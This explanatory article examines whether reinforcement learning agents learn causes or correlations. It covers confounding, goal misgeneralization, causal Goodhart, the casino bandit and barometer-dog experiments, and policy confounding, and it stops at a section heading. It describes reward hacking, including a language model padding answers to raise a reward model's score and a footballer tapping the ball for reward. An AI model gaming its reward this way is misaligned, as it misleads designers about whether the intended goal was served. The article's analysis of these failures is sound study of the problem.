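# Do reinforcement learning agents learn causes or correlations when the reward is imperfect?

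## Causes, correlations and rewards: the basic ideas

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect reward, a number it receives after each action. Everything the agent acts on is its environment. Researchers have used reinforcement learning to build programs that play Go and video games, to control robots, and to make language models more helpful. The designers choose the reward and hope that an agent that collects plenty of it will also do what they intended.

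That hope can fail in two ways. An agent may respond to something that merely accompanied reward during training, and act wrongly once the two no longer occur together. Or the reward may have measured the designers' goal poorly from the start, in which case an agent that has learned exactly what produces reward can serve that goal worse than one that hasn't. Discussions of whether such agents "learn causes" often treat these as one problem. Distinguishing them requires some terms from reinforcement learning and some from the study of causation.

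### Learning from reward

A reinforcement learning agent might control a simulated footballer. At each step the agent observes the *state* of its environment (where the ball and the players are), chooses an *action* such as running, turning or kicking, and then receives a reward and a new state. The reward might be 1 when its team scores and 0 otherwise. The *policy* is the rule by which the agent chooses actions from what it observes. In most modern systems that rule is a neural network, and training adjusts the numbers inside it.

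Goals are rare, and a good backward pass earns nothing on the spot, so an agent that looked only at the next reward would play badly. Training therefore aims at the *return*, the sum of all the rewards to come, with later ones counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the next reward, r₁ is the one after it, and the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a book-length overview, gives an example with γ = 0.99. A reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17, so the agent has a slight incentive to reach it sooner. The *value* of a state is the return the agent can expect from there if it keeps following its policy. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) contrasts reward, which measures immediate performance, with value, which measures performance in the long run. For example,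 a striker alone in front of an open goal has earned no reward yet, but the state has a high value.

Some algorithms learn values first and derive the policy from them. Q-learning keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the return from taking action a in state s. After each step it moves that estimate toward the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action, and the policy is to take the action with the highest estimate. Policy-gradient algorithms instead adjust the policy's parameters directly, in whatever direction raises the expected return. Both kinds of algorithm receive the reward only as a number, so it doesn't distinguish between two policies that collect the same return in the training situations, even if they respond to entirely different things.

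Algorithms also differ in whose experience they use. *On-policy* methods learn only from the current policy's own behaviour. *Off-policy* methods, such as Q-learning, can also learn from actions chosen by earlier versions of the policy, other agents or people. *Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Deng, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes offline learning, where the agent cannot act during training and must learn from a fixed set of records. An agent that does act also has to explore by sometimes taking an action other than the one it currently rates best. A common method is to act at random with some small probability. What an agent can learn about causes depends a good deal on who chose the actions in the data, and on what grounds.

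### Seeing and doing

Two quantities correlate when knowing one helps to predict the other. That is enough for prediction and can be badly misleading for action. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a clinic that treats a chronic disease. Scale the patients' ages so that they spread evenly between 0 and 1. The doctors give treatment A to the oldest fifth, those aged 0.8 and over, and treatment B to everyone else. On treatment A, a patient younger than 0.4 recovers. Treatment B is a little worse, and only patients younger than 0.3 recover on it. (Bareinboim and colleagues leave the size of this gap open; 0.1 keeps the arithmetic simple.)

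Now suppose an analyst has the clinic's records of treatments and recoveries, without the ages. Nobody on treatment A recovered, because all of them were old. The patients on treatment B make up 80% of the total, and those younger than 0.3 got well, which gives a recovery rate of 0.3/0.8, or 37.5%:

P(recovery | A) = 0 and P(recovery | B) = 0.375

B looks far better. But if the clinic gave everybody treatment A, 40% would recover, and if it gave everybody treatment B, 30% would:

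P(recovery | do(A)) = 0.4 and P(recovery | do(B)) = 0.3

P(Y | X) is the probability of Y among the cases in which X happened to take a certain value. P(Y | do(X)) is the probability of Y when somebody sets X to that value from outside, which is called an *intervention*. In a model of the clinic, an intervention replaces the rule by which doctors choose treatments with a fixed treatment and leaves everything else (the ages, the biology) as it was.

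Age is a *confounder* because it affects both which treatment patients get and whether they recover. This produces a correlation between the two that has nothing to do with how well the treatments work. The apparent advantage of treatment B is a *spurious correlation*, which vanishes, and in this case reverses, when someone intervenes. Correlations can also mislead when causation runs the other way. *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (Schulte and Poupart, 2024) uses the example of illness and visits to the doctor. Illness leads people to visit the doctor, but staying away does not make them healthier.

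If the confounder is on record, it is sometimes possible to get from seeing to doing by calculation. When Z is the only common cause of X and Y, the formula is

P(Y | do(X)) = Σ_z P(Y | X, Z = z) P(Z = z)

This means comparing the treatments among patients of the same age, then averaging over the ages in the population. The clinic's records would not allow even this comparison, because no patient younger than 0.8 received treatment A. Treatment follows age so closely that more records collected under the same habits would not help. A doctor would have to give treatment A to a young patient and see what happens.

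In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), the computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts such questions into three levels, which he calls seeing, doing and imagining. Seeing concerns P(y | x), as in "How likely is a disease, given a symptom?" Doing concerns P(y | do(x)), as in "If I take aspirin, will my headache go away?" Imagining concerns what would have happened otherwise, given what did happen, as in "My headache has gone, but was it the aspirin?" Answers at a higher level can be used to answer questions at the lower levels, but not the reverse. For example, a shop's sales records can show that customers who buy toothpaste tend to buy floss, but the records alone don't show what would happen if the shop doubled the price.

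A reinforcement learning agent acts, so it seems to belong on the level of doing. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) puts multi-armed bandits there. These are the simplest reinforcement learning problems, in which the agent repeatedly picks one of several options with unknown payoffs. Schulte and Poupart argue more generally that the probabilities an agent learns from its own experience are causal, because the agent has access to whatever led it to act, so no hidden common cause can link its exploratory actions to its rewards. The argument does not hold when the agent learns offline from someone who could see more than it can. In their example, a coach studies a player's shots without knowing that the player is injured. The injury affects both the decision to shoot and the chance of scoring, much as age does in the clinic.

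This argument is correct, but it applies only to actions. The agent learns from its own experience the probability of reward given do(action) and an observed state. It sets the action but only observes most of the state. If two features of the state always appear together in training, the agent can try every available action and still have no evidence about which feature the reward depends on, unless one of its actions separates them. An agent can therefore know what its actions cause and still pursue the wrong goal.

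### The reward and the goal

The *true reward* scores what the designers want, and the *proxy reward* is the score the agent trains on. They usually differ because what people want is hard to write down and often hard to measure. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives the example of traffic control, where a few self-driving cars help regulate the flow of human drivers. The true reward is higher when total commuting time is lower. A designer might well use average speed as the proxy, because faster traffic is correlated with shorter commutes when people drive as they normally do.

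Their definition makes that last condition explicit. A reward function counts as a proxy if it correlates with the true reward over the states and actions that some *base policy* visits, here a model of ordinary human driving. Reward hacking occurs when optimizing the proxy yields a lower true reward than the base policy does. The correlation requirement excludes reward functions that nobody would mistake for a measure of the goal, such as the true reward with its sign flipped. The comparison with the base policy ensures that a merely mediocre result does not count as hacking.

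A proxy reward is *misspecified* if it differs from the true reward in some situations. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) describes three ways this can happen. The proxy may weight the right considerations wrongly, for instance by giving smooth acceleration too little weight relative to commuting time. It may use a different quantity to capture the same concept, as seems to happen when average speed replaces commuting time. Or it may measure the right thing over too narrow a domain. Laidlaw and colleagues think that rewards for complex tasks are nearly always misspecified in practice. If so, the useful question is whether training will push the agent into the situations where the reward is wrong.

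### Two questions, four outcomes

A policy can depend on a correlation between some cue and the reward, and the reward itself can depend on a correlation between what it measures and what the designers want. Each correlation can hold or fail regardless of the other, which gives four combinations.

| | Policy responds to what causes the measured reward | Policy responds to something that accompanied the measured reward in training |
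|---|---|---|
| Reward matches the goal | Intended behaviour | Goal misgeneralization: the agent competently pursues the wrong goal in new situations |
| Reward differs from the goal | Reward hacking: the agent raises its score in ways that do not serve the goal | Behaviour that may look harmless until conditions change |

The footballer example can illustrate all four cells. Suppose first that the agent is rewarded for scoring, and that this is what the designers want. In every training match, a red advertising hoarding stands behind the opponents' goal. One policy takes the ball toward the goalposts and another takes it toward the hoarding. Both score, so an observer cannot tell them apart. If the hoarding is then moved to the touchline, the first agent plays as before, while the second still dribbles skilfully past defenders but shoots at the hoarding.

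This failure is called goal misgeneralization, and researchers have observed it in trained game-playing agents. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a gap between the intended objective, which is the reward used in training, and the behavioural objective, which is what the agent appears to optimize in the new environment. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) requires that the agent still be capable of the intended task. The player meets this condition because it still dribbles neatly. If moving the hoarding made it run in circles, that would be an ordinary breakdown. The same paper says an agent has a "goal" if its behaviour is consistent with pursuing something, even if the agent doesn't represent or want it.

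In the bottom row, the reward is different. *Reinforcement Learning* mentions the danger of rewarding a football-playing agent for contact with the ball: it might learn to touch the ball, step off and touch it again for as long as the match lasts. This agent understands what produces reward. The problem is entirely in the reward, and a better learner would only touch the ball more often. Designers have also seen this kind of reward hacking in practice.

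In the last cell, the reward is faulty and the agent learns a correlate of it. Suppose the reward is still for touches, but the agent has learned to stay close to one particular teammate, who usually had the ball in training. It gets a fair number of touches and looks like a willing team player, because it never discovered that tapping the ball on the spot earns more reward. The two faults partly cancel. Touching the ball is also somewhat correlated with playing to win, so an agent trained on touches might learn to play to win. It would then have learned a correlate of the measured reward that is also what the designers wanted. Neither outcome is reliable. The teammate may leave, and more varied training, which should stop the agent from following the teammate, may lead it to discover tapping. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that a faulty objective and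 faulty generalization from it can occur together.

The AI safety literature also makes this division, under other names. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) distinguishes *outer alignment*, which means matching the training objective to the programmers' goal, from *inner alignment*, which means matching the trained system's own objective to the training objective. The paper is about networks that search internally for ways to achieve some objective. Shah and colleagues drop this assumption, so their version covers the hoarding-chaser whether or not its network searches this way.

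### Causal with respect to what?

The ball-tapping agent shows why the word "causal" is incomplete unless we name the outcome. Tapping the ball causes the measured reward but does not cause the team to win. In the notation above, do(tap) raises the expected reward without raising the chance of winning, and may lower it. The policy is causal with respect to the reward and correlational with respect to winning, so a report that the agent "has learned the causal structure of its task" could describe an agent that helps its team win or one that only collects reward.

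Developers often train language models against a reward model, a second network that predicts how people would rate an answer. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a hypothetical example in which long answers tend to be good only because informative answers are both longer and better. Informativeness is then a confounder of length and quality. A reward model may learn to treat length as a sign of quality, and a language model trained against it will write longer answers that are no better. The language model has found a real cause of higher scores, since padding an answer does raise its score, but the reward model is wrong to score length as if it caused quality.

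This is called causal Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop working once people make it a target. The term comes from a classification by Manheim and Garrabrant, which *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarizes. In causal Goodhart, the proxy correlates with the goal but does not cause it, so intervening on the proxy may not advance the goal. Better causal learning does not necessarily make agents safer, because an agent that better understands what causes a faulty reward is better placed to exploit the fault.

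### Breaking the correlation

Training scores can't show which policy an agent has learned. As Shah and colleagues point out, two settings of a network's parameters can both perform well on the training data but perform differently on the test data. Which one training produces depends on the biases of the network and the algorithm, and on chance, such as the network's random starting parameters. Langosco and colleagues expect an agent to be more likely to learn a correlate when the correlate is simpler to pick out than the real source of reward, or when it gives more frequent feedback. For example, a big red rectangle may well be easier for a network to find than a pair of thin white posts.

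Intervening in the agent's world does work, as the doctor would have to do in the clinic. The experimenter takes two things that always went together, here the goal and the hoarding, and moves the hoarding while leaving the goal in place. If the agent still heads for the goal, its policy did not depend on the hoarding. If it heads for the hoarding, its policy was correlational. If it does neither and flounders, the test reveals a loss of skill but little about what the agent was pursuing.

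The agent should get no further training in the altered world, because the result would then show what it can learn there rather than what it had already learned. An agent heading for the hoarding will sometimes reach the goal by accident, so it should be compared with an agent that cannot see the goal. The test can also only distinguish between things that the experimenter moved apart. If the grass is worn in front of every goal, a policy that follows worn grass will still pass the hoarding test.

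Correlations in training are often imperfect, which makes the outcome harder to predict. If the hoarding stood behind the goal in 99 matches out of 100, a policy that follows the hoarding does slightly worse than one that follows the goal, so training slightly favours the latter. Experiments are needed to show whether this small difference is enough to make the agent follow the goal.

The reward needs a similar test, except that here training itself can break the correlation between the proxy reward and the true reward. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* describes a procedure in which an agent is trained on the proxy and then evaluated on the true reward. The two scores may diverge as optimization moves the agent away from the ordinary behaviour for which the proxy was a fair measure. This test requires a true reward that someone can compute. Simulators can supply one because their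 makers decide what counts as success, but no such formula exists for most of what people want from a language model, so the experimenter has to use human judgement or another proxy.

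## Two small problems with hidden causes: a casino and a barometer

Schulte and Poupart state their argument that an agent's own experience is causal as a theorem with a precise condition. Two toy problems look like counterexamples. In one, standard learning algorithms play slot machines no better than random choice, although a simple rule would win 50% more often. In the other, a simulated dog learns to press a button on a barometer, as if that would make the sun come out.

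### When experience is causal

The theorem concerns the behavioural policy, which produced the data, and the learned policy, which the agent builds from that data. Schulte and Poupart call the two *observation-equivalent* if they choose actions based on the same observations, even if the actions differ. For example, an agent that explores by acting at random one time in twenty behaves differently from the policy it is learning, but both respond to the same observations. The condition therefore covers both on-policy methods and off-policy methods such as Q-learning, provided that the agent gathers the experience itself.

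The proof comes down to a cancellation. Suppose the agent observes a state s, takes an action a and gets a reward r, while a hidden factor z also affects the reward. Among the cases in its experience where it took action a in state s, the probability of the reward is

P(r | s, a) = Σ_z P(z | s) P(a | s) P(r | s, z, a) / Σ_z P(z | s) P(a | s)

The agent cannot see z, so its probability of choosing a is P(a | s) whatever z happens to be. That term is the same throughout and cancels, which leaves

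Σ_z P(z | s) P(r | s, z, a) = P(r | s, do(a))

If whoever chose the actions could see z, the term would be P(a | s, z) instead. It would not cancel because it would vary with z, and the data would overrepresent the values of z for which that person tended to choose a.

The argument requires the agent to have tried a in state s at least occasionally. The agent does not need to know every cause of its actions, because a hidden cause is a problem only if it affects both the action and the reward. The random numbers that drive exploration, for example, are a hidden cause of the action but have no effect on the reward.

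Schulte and Poupart work through a simple version of the coach and the injured player. The player is fit half the time and close to the goal half the time, and shoots only when both are true. A shot goes in if the player is fit and close and the goalkeeper is unfit, and the goalkeeper is unfit half the time. The coach can see where the player is but not whether the player is fit. In the coach's records, shots from close range go in half the time. If the coach then orders a shot whenever the player is close, the player will be unfit half the time and the success rate will fall to a quarter. The player, who knows about the injury, would have correctly estimated a success rate of one half for shots taken when fit.

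Now suppose the coach sees the player get close to the goal and decline to shoot. In this model, that can only mean the player is unfit, so an order to shoot would have no chance of success. The coach has learned something about the hidden cause from the player's decision. The casino problem depends on the same kind of inference.

A gap between the records and the truth can arise wherever the learner sees less than the person it learns from. Schulte and Poupart also describe a car that learns to drive from drone footage, which shows where the other cars were but not the brake lights the human drivers were reacting to. Learning from others is safe when the learner can see everything relevant. AlphaGo, the Go program, began by learning from games between masters, and a Go board is fully visible to everyone. In the published version of the paper, *When Should Reinforcement Learning Use Causal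 Reasoning?* (2025), Schulte and Poupart test for this condition by asking whether the learner itself could carry out the policy that produced the data. The coach could not, because someone who can't see fitness can't follow the instruction "shoot when fit".

### The casino

Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl (2015), in *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders*, imagine a casino that studies its customers before it installs new slot machines. In the version that Bareinboim and colleagues give in their 2026 introduction, the machines stand in pairs, one blinking and one quiet, and it is a matter of chance which is which. Half of the gamblers are drunk. Sober gamblers are shy and prefer the quiet machine, and drunk ones go for the blinking one, but none of them notices this habit. The machines have cameras and can tell who is drunk. The casino uses this to set the chance of winning:

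| Gambler | On the machine the gambler is inclined to play | On the other machine |
|---|---|---|
| Sober | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Drunk | 0.20 | 0.40 |

Each of the two machines, M1 and M2, is the blinking one half the time, so each attracts an even mix of drunk and sober players. Anyone watching the casino floor will see a win rate of 0.15 on both, but the law requires at least 0.30. State inspectors check the machines with a randomized experiment, paying gamblers to play a machine chosen by coin toss. They find a win rate of exactly 0.30 on both machines, so the casino passes even though its ordinary customers win at half the legal minimum rate.

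P(win | M1) = P(win | M2) = 0.15

P(win | do(M1)) = P(win | do(M2)) = 0.30

Like the inspectors, a standard bandit algorithm tries both machines, estimates what each pays, and finds no difference. Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl ran four well-known algorithms on the problem, and none picked the better machine more often than chance, however long it played.

The two sets of figures nevertheless contain enough information to do better. Consider everybody whom the inspectors sent to M1. Half of them had been about to play M1 anyway. They are just like the people an observer sees playing M1 on an ordinary evening, so they won 15% of the time. The other half had been about to play M2, and their win rate x is unknown. Since the average was 0.30,

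0.30 = ½ × 0.15 + ½ × x, so x = 0.45

The same calculation works for M2, so gamblers who go against their inclination win 45% of the time, three times as often as those who follow it. This matches the payout table, where the average of 0.50 and 0.40 is 0.45. The equation weights each inclination by one half because the two are equally common, and a different split would need different weights.

Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl propose a decision rule based on this comparison. The usual rule is to choose the action a with the highest E[Y | do(a)], where Y is the payout. Theirs is to choose the action with the highest

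E[Y_a | X = x]

Here x is the machine the gambler is about to play, and Y_a is the payout the gambler would get on machine a. Before pulling a lever, the gambler notes which one they intend to pull and asks how well people with that intention do on each machine. This question belongs to Pearl's level of imagining, because it is about what would happen if someone about to do one thing did another. The rule can never do worse on average than the usual one, since the gambler can ignore the intention. The two perform equally well when no hidden factor affects both the intention and the payout.

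Simple algebra gives the missing number when there are two machines, but with three, the equation for each machine would contain two unknowns, which no amount of watching and ordinary randomizing could determine. Experimenters can instead stop gamblers just before they play and record which machine they intended to use before assigning one at random. This gives a separate win rate for every combination of intended and actual machine.

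Each algorithm made 1,000 plays per simulation, and the results were averaged over 1,000 simulations. An algorithm's regret is how much less it won than a player who always picks the better machine. Thompson sampling, a standard algorithm that chooses each option about as often as that option seems likely to be the best, had a regret of 150. Guessing does equally badly, since winning at a rate of 0.30 instead of 0.45 loses 150 wins over 1,000 plays. Thompson sampling that received the gambler's inclination as an extra input had a regret of 11. The paper's causal version, which also started with the win rates observed on the casino floor, had a regret of about 1.

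In a second casino from the same paper, the two machines have different win rates. Players who choose their own machine win 40% of the time on M1 and 15% on M2, but in a randomized experiment M2 is slightly better, at 37.5% against 35%. The best policy is again to play the machine one was not inclined to choose, which neither comparison shows. This policy wins 60% of the time for players inclined toward M1 and 30% for those inclined toward M2, or 45% on average. Regret was 84 for ordinary Thompson sampling, 13 when it took the inclination as an input, and 5 for the causal version.

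*Compliance-Aware Bandits* (2016) applies the casino problem to medicine. Rich patients always take a treatment because they can afford it, and they are healthier anyway, while poor patients take it only if a doctor prescribes it. Wealth plays the same role as drink and blinking lights in the casino. But acting against an inclination is harder here, because overruling what a patient or doctor was about to do would often be unethical or impossible. The paper instead uses records of who complied with their assigned treatment, which also partly reveal the hidden groups.

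### Does a program have inclinations?

Schulte and Poupart reply that the casino example depends on a peculiarity of people, who may not know why one machine appeals to them more than the other. A computer program's interface specifies its inputs, and those inputs cause its outputs. A learning algorithm with access to the program can therefore probably observe what causes the program's choices.

For a program that plays alone, this seems right. Its "inclination" is a function of its inputs and some random numbers, so an algorithm that already takes those inputs into account would learn nothing more from the inclination. The casino does not contradict the theorem either. The standard algorithms correctly estimated P(win | do(M1)) as 0.30. They lost because they did not know who was drunk or which machine was blinking, and the gambler's inclination carries some of that information. The regret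 of 11 supports this, since an ordinary algorithm recovered more than 90% of the loss once it had the missing input.

Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl anticipate part of this, pointing out that some variables are unsafe to add as inputs and that telling which are safe takes some knowledge of how the data came about. The gambler's inclination happens to be safe. The reply also has little bearing on programs that work alongside people. Bareinboim and colleagues describe a stock-control system that sees the order a shop manager intends to place and then decides whether to change it. The manager may know things about demand that the system doesn't, so a system that ignores the intended order loses evidence. The hidden causes in this case influence the manager's decision, and the rule from the casino is useful.

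Another gap arises even when no person is involved. The learning algorithm may not have kept a program's inputs, even if they were available in principle. The barometer problem is an example.

The dispute is partly about the scope of a research programme. Deng and colleagues use *causal reinforcement learning* as an umbrella term for methods that add assumptions or knowledge about the causal model behind the data. Bareinboim and colleagues propose an ambitious version that represents the environment as a set of causal mechanisms and gives the agent a diagram of what affects what. The agent can then combine other people's records with its own experiments, work out which variables are worth intervening on, and imitate experts who see more than it does. They argue that more data, memory and computing power would not solve all such problems without an explicit account of causes.

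Schulte and Poupart expect causal models to help most in offline learning, where confounding is a real danger. They say a causal model can also help online by showing which observations an agent may ignore. It can also answer questions in hindsight, which the agent's ordinary statistics cannot. Suppose their footballer is fit and close to the goal but doesn't shoot, and the team scores a moment later. This shows that the goalkeeper was unfit, so an earlier shot would certainly have gone in, although at the time its chance was only one half. A learner with a causal model could add that imagined shot to its training data.

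### The barometer

In *Causal Campbell-Goodhart's law and Reinforcement Learning*, Ashton (2020) built a problem small enough to solve by hand. A dog in Scotland wants to go for a walk and has to decide when to leave and whether to wear a coat. It earns 8 for walking in the sun without a coat and 4 for walking in the rain with one. It loses 8 if it wears a coat in the sun or goes without one in the rain. The walk ends the episode.

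The dog needs to know the weather during the walk, which depends on air pressure now. High pressure brings sun 90% of the time and low pressure brings rain 90% of the time. The dog can't observe the pressure, but it can see the current weather and a barometer that is right 90% of the time. Instead of leaving, it can wait for one period or spend that period pressing a button on the barometer. Either choice carries a penalty of 1. The button sets the next reading to high but doesn't affect the pressure.

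In Ashton's first experiment the pressure is high or low with equal chances in every period, regardless of what it was before. After an honest high reading the pressure is high with probability 0.9, so the chance of sun is

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

and leaving without a coat is worth 0.82 × 8 − 0.18 × 8 = 5.12. After a low reading the chance of rain is also 0.82, but walking in a coat is less fun, so leaving with one is worth only 0.82 × 4 − 0.18 × 8 = 1.84. It pays to wait for something better. Half of all honest readings are high, so a dog that waits for one will wait one period on average, and the policy is worth 5.12 − 1 = 4.12.

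A dog that presses the button after a low reading gets its high reading at once. By then the pressure is a fresh coin toss about which the reading carries no information, and leaving without a coat is worth ½ × 8 − ½ × 8 = 0. Half the time the first reading is high and the dog earns 5.12. Otherwise it pays 1 for the press and gets nothing back:

½ × 5.12 + ½ × (0 − 1) = 2.06

Ashton trained two widely used algorithms on the problem, each ten times from scratch, using a standard software library with its default settings. DQN, or deep Q-network, is Q-learning with a neural network. It is off-policy and learns from random batches of past experience stored in a *replay memory*. A2C is on-policy and learns a policy and an estimate of values at the same time.

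| Policy | Worth by calculation | Average reward measured | Runs that learned it, pressure hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for a high reading, then leave without a coat | 4.12 | 4.15 | A2C 10 of 10, DQN none |
| Leave at once, with or without a coat as the barometer suggests | 3.48 | – | none |
| Press the button if the reading is low, then leave without a coat | 2.06 | 2.05 | DQN 10 of 10, A2C none |

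The results split cleanly between the two algorithms, with DQN doing worse despite training for five times as many episodes as A2C (100,000 against 20,000). But when Ashton let the dog see the pressure, DQN found the best policy in all ten runs and A2C in only seven, so DQN is not simply the weaker algorithm. DQN had trouble with the button only when the pressure was hidden.

In the second experiment, the pressure stays the same from one period to the next with probability 0.75. The current weather becomes a useful second clue, because it reflects the pressure one period earlier. Waiting is less attractive, since low pressure will probably stay low. A2C again found the best policy in all ten runs, which is to follow the barometer but wait for a period when the reading is low and the sun is shining. It earned 3.58 on average.

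DQN did much worse, at 0.87. In eight runs it pressed the button whenever the reading was low, as before, a policy worth about 0.78. In the other two it pressed unless the reading was high and the weather was sunny, which is a little better because it makes some use of the weather. Pressing is now harmful. After a low reading, the pressure is still low with probability 0.7 when the dog sets off, so the chance of sun is only 0.34. Leaving without a coat then loses 2.56 on average, in addition to the penalty for pressing.

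### Honest readings and forced readings

In training, the dog often pressed the button, dressed for sunshine and got wet, but DQN never learned from these walks because its state doesn't include its last action. DQN receives only the current reading and the current weather. A high reading that reflects the pressure and one that the dog produced by pressing the button are therefore the same state, and DQN can give them only one value.

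In the first experiment, suppose that a share f of the high readings in the replay memory are forced. Leaving without a coat is worth 5.12 after an honest high reading and 0 after a forced one, so DQN's estimate for the combined state should settle at about

5.12 × (1 − f)

That is too low for honest readings and too high for forced ones. The Q-learning update then passes the error back to the button, because it sets the value of pressing to the penalty for the press plus the value of the next state, "high reading". When the dog gets wet, the update lowers the value of leaving after a high reading, but it doesn't directly lower the value of pressing the button. The next sunny walk after an honest reading raises the value of leaving again.

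Under this arithmetic, pressing looks better than waiting whenever a high reading looks better than a low one, because both actions reduce the reward by 1 but a press always leads to a high reading and waiting does so only half the time. Whether pressing also looks better than leaving in a coat depends on f, the share of high readings that are forced. The coat is worth 1.84, so pressing looks better only if −1 + 5.12 × (1 − f) is more than 1.84, which requires f to be below about 44%. A dog that acts completely at random forces 40% of the high readings, so early experience favours the button. A dog that presses after every low reading forces half of them, so if it learned only from its latest behaviour, it should switch to the coat.

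DQN kept using the button, which fits Ashton's two-part hypothesis. First, DQN's replay memory mixes rewards from walks after genuine readings with rewards from walks after button presses. Second, DQN is off-policy, so good results from policies that leave the button alone also raise the value of policies that use it. A2C learns only from what its current policy does. Ashton suggests that this policy supplies the missing information, because if the dog never presses the button, every high reading it sees is genuine.

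The experiment does not isolate that difference. A2C, as usually implemented, also credits an action with the rewards that arrive over the next several steps, so a wet walk can count directly against the press that preceded it. This alone might explain A2C's success. Testing that would require giving DQN the same multi-step updates or limiting its memory to recent behaviour, and Ashton did neither. Ashton also warns that A2C's success may be specific to this environment. On-policy learning is not a general cure, since off-policy learning does better in a task where memories of varied behaviour break a correlation that the agent's current habits create.

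Remembering the last action would remove the ambiguity by splitting the state "high reading" into "high reading, button not pressed" and "high reading, button pressed". In the first experiment, leaving without a coat would be worth 5.12 if the button had not been pressed and 0 if it had. A dog that had just pressed the button would do best to wait for a reading the button hadn't affected, which is worth −1 + 4.12 = 3.12, so pressing would be worth 2.12. Waiting instead of pressing is worth 3.12, so the dog would no longer choose the button. Ashton agrees that adding past states and actions may solve the problem, but doubts that this will always be possible. In real applications, the effects of an action can last longer than any practical amount of history could cover.

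The barometer example doesn't contradict the theorem either. In Schulte and Poupart's version, the agent's state includes its beliefs about whatever it cannot see, based on everything it has observed and done. A dog with such beliefs would not treat a forced reading as genuine. Even without them, the low value that DQN learns for leaving after a high reading can be a correct causal estimate for the mixture of readings in its experience. But that mixture depends on how often the dog presses, so an estimate that is right on average across genuine and forced readings is useless for deciding whether to force one.

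### Causal Goodhart

Under Manheim and Garrabrant's 2018 classification, Ashton counts the barometer as a case of causal Goodhart, because the dog can intervene on a proxy that predicts the weather without causing it. In the first experiment,

P(sun | high reading) = 0.82 and P(sun | do(high reading)) = 0.5

The first number holds only for readings that nobody has tampered with. Pressure affects both the reading and the coming weather, but pressing the button makes the reading independent of pressure. The second number is therefore the overall frequency of sunshine. A policy that uses the first number in place of the second will keep giving up reward to produce high readings that don't make sunshine more likely.

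The dog earns its reward for being properly dressed on its walk, not for a high barometer reading, which is only a proxy. The reward is correct, but the dog halves it by pressing the button in pursuit of a high reading. By contrast, a language model that pads its answers does raise its score. According to Ashton, most of the AI failures that people discuss under Goodhart's law are like the padding, where the system successfully maximizes a measure that its designers chose badly.

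The dog trains and walks under the same Scottish weather, so its failure differs from goal misgeneralization, where an agent fails because its world has changed. It still makes the mistake after 100,000 episodes. The mistake is at least visible in the training score, but only to someone who knows what a good score would be. Ashton could compare 2.05 with 4.12 because the problem is small enough to solve on paper.

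## A corridor task in which the agent's own routine misleads it

Ashton's dog treated forced readings as genuine because its state did not include its last action. Even when an agent's input includes the relevant fact, the agent can learn to ignore it if its own routine makes that fact redundant.

### A key and a door

Key2Door is a corridor with seven positions, numbered 0 to 6 from left to right. A key is near the left end and a door is at the right end. The agent observes its position and whether it has the key, and it can move left or right. It earns 1 for reaching the door with the key and nothing for reaching it without the key, and it loses 0.01 for every step. In training it always starts at position 2, so the best policy is to go left, pick up the key, then go right to the door.

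An agent on this route passes position 2 twice, first without the key and then with it, so it has to check for the key there. From position 3 onward it always has the key. A policy that moves right whenever the position is 3 or more therefore earns exactly as much reward as one that checks for the key at every position.

The test starts the agent at position 6, beside the door and without the key. An agent that checks for the key will walk back to fetch it, while one that relies on position will try the door and earn nothing. The corridor and the rewards are the same as in training. The agent could have reached position 6 without the key during training by walking right first, but it stopped doing so once it settled into its route.

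This version of the task comes from *Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025). In an earlier version, from *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023), the agent's current observation does not show whether it has the key, so the agent must infer this from a record of its past positions.

In this corridor, the agent itself creates the correlation between position and key by always doing the same thing. In the goal misgeneralization experiments of Langosco and colleagues, by contrast, the researchers arranged for some feature of the training environment to accompany the reward.

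### Policy confounding

Suau and colleagues call this *policy confounding*. A policy π confounds a representation Φ if, for some state s_t and action a_t,

R^π(Φ(s_t), a_t) ≠ R^π(do(Φ(s_t)), a_t)

or

P^π(Φ(s_{t+1}) | Φ(s_t), a_t) ≠ P^π(Φ(s_{t+1}) | do(Φ(s_t)), a_t)

The state s_t is everything the agent could take into account at time t, including its memory. The representation Φ(s_t) is the part it uses, such as only its position. R^π(Φ(s_t), a_t) is the reward for action a_t in the states that match this representation and that the agent visits when it follows π. The intervention do(Φ(s_t)) fixes only the variables in the representation, so the right-hand side covers every matching state, including those the policy never visits. The second line is the same comparison for the next state.

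In the corridor, suppose the representation contains only the position L. Under the best policy,

R^π(L = 6, right) = 1

because the agent always has the key by then. But R^π(do(L = 6), right) can be 1 or 0, since somebody who puts the agent at position 6 may or may not give it the key. The policy is the confounder, because it determines both where the agent is and whether it has already fetched the key.

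Suau and colleagues prove that this happens whenever a policy lets the agent drop a variable that it would need in general. If the reward and the next state were the same under do(Φ), the smaller representation would be accurate in every state, so the agent would not need the dropped variable in general. Good policies are especially likely to have this effect because they take the agent along the same few routes. A routine can also make an irrelevant variable useful. For example, an agent that always takes the same path through a maze could ignore its surroundings and choose its moves by the clock.

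They test for the problem with *out-of-trajectory* tests, which force the agent onto a path that was possible in training but that it does not normally take. Their example is a robot that fetches coffee from one room and photocopies from another. When the corridor to the coffee machine is blocked, the robot has to go through the copy room and comes back with a photocopy, because it had previously entered that room only when somebody wanted copies. A wet floor would be a different kind of test, since the robot has never had to walk on one.

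### Three small environments

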